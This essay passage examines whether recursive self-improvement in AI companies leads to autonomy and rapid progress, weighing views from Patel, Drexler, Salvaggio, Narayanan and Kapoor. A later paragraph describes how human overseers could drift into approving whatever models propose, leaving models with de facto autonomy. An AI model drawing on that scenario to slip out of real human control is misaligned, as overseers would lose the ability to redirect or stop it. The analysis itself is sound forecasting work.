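People set the goal in every self-improvement loop that researchers have built so far, which fits this picture. Patel's view of AI research also supports it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he responds to the criticism that AI can prove theorems but can't ask powerful questions. AI has nevertheless solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Good questions matter a great deal to mathematicians because they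 want to understand their subject. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and a system that only solves well-defined problems could find many such methods.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he still thinks models learn poorly on the job. He reasons, as in the argument about Portuguese, that one ability brings the rest. In his version that ability is skill at AI research, which would supply the missing abilities by producing a better model. This avoids the circularity because the researchers and their company can do the remembering and the training until a model can do them for itself.

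Drexler was less accurate about how companies would organise the work. They have mostly built general models that can take on a whole project, instead of large numbers of narrow services. Handing over a whole project saves the effort of dividing it into limited tasks. Patel cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% six months earlier. An agent that leads a project has to set many subgoals. Subgoal-setting may be unnecessary in principle, but companies that use it will probably move faster than those that don't.

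If Drexler is right, AI services could improve themselves even without a general ability to set goals. They wouldn't be autonomous, though, because they would stop once people stopped requesting work.

### What is the "self" that improves?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. According to a technical paper he cites, anyone who builds a self-improvement loop assumes that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgement. For example, a test suite might replace a programmer who reads the code. Salvaggio thinks today's models can't produce equally good signals for every part of the process. He also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because agents copied from one model tend to converge on the same tasks.

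His question is harder to answer for a whole company. Suppose researchers choose a problem, one model runs the experiments, a second model grades them, and managers decide which method to use in the next big training run. The new model is better, but the old models' weights haven't changed. The company as a whole has improved itself, and it had goals before it had any AI. Much of the gain may also come from better data rather than a better network design. Patel describes a study he funded of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in next-token training than better designs did.

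This weakens the step from self-improvement to autonomy, but not the case that progress could become very fast, since a company can speed up its progress whatever we call the thing that is improving. As long as people in the loop make real decisions, they can redirect the process or stop it. But if they come to approve whatever the models propose because they can't keep up, the models will have gained a good deal of autonomy without anyone training them to choose goals, even though people are still formally in the loop.

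### Do outside bottlenecks set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that faster research inside AI companies would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace because organisations change slowly, mistakes in fields like medicine can do serious harm, and developers can learn some things only by watching people use a product. On this view, even if a system became very good at improving itself, its effect on the world would still be limited by how quickly people could put it to use.

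Planned Obsolescence replies that such obstacles probably wouldn't delay automation within the AI industry itself by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. An AI company can use a new tool in its own research as soon as the tool is good enough. It serves no patients, faces little regulation of its internal work and already wants to automate as much as it can. If a supplier is slow to change, the company can take over that part of the business. This argument is more convincing for software than for hardware, since a chip factory takes years to build.

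The two positions are partly about different things, since AI research could speed up enormously while hospitals and law firms changed slowly. Some forecasts roughly fit this pattern. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.
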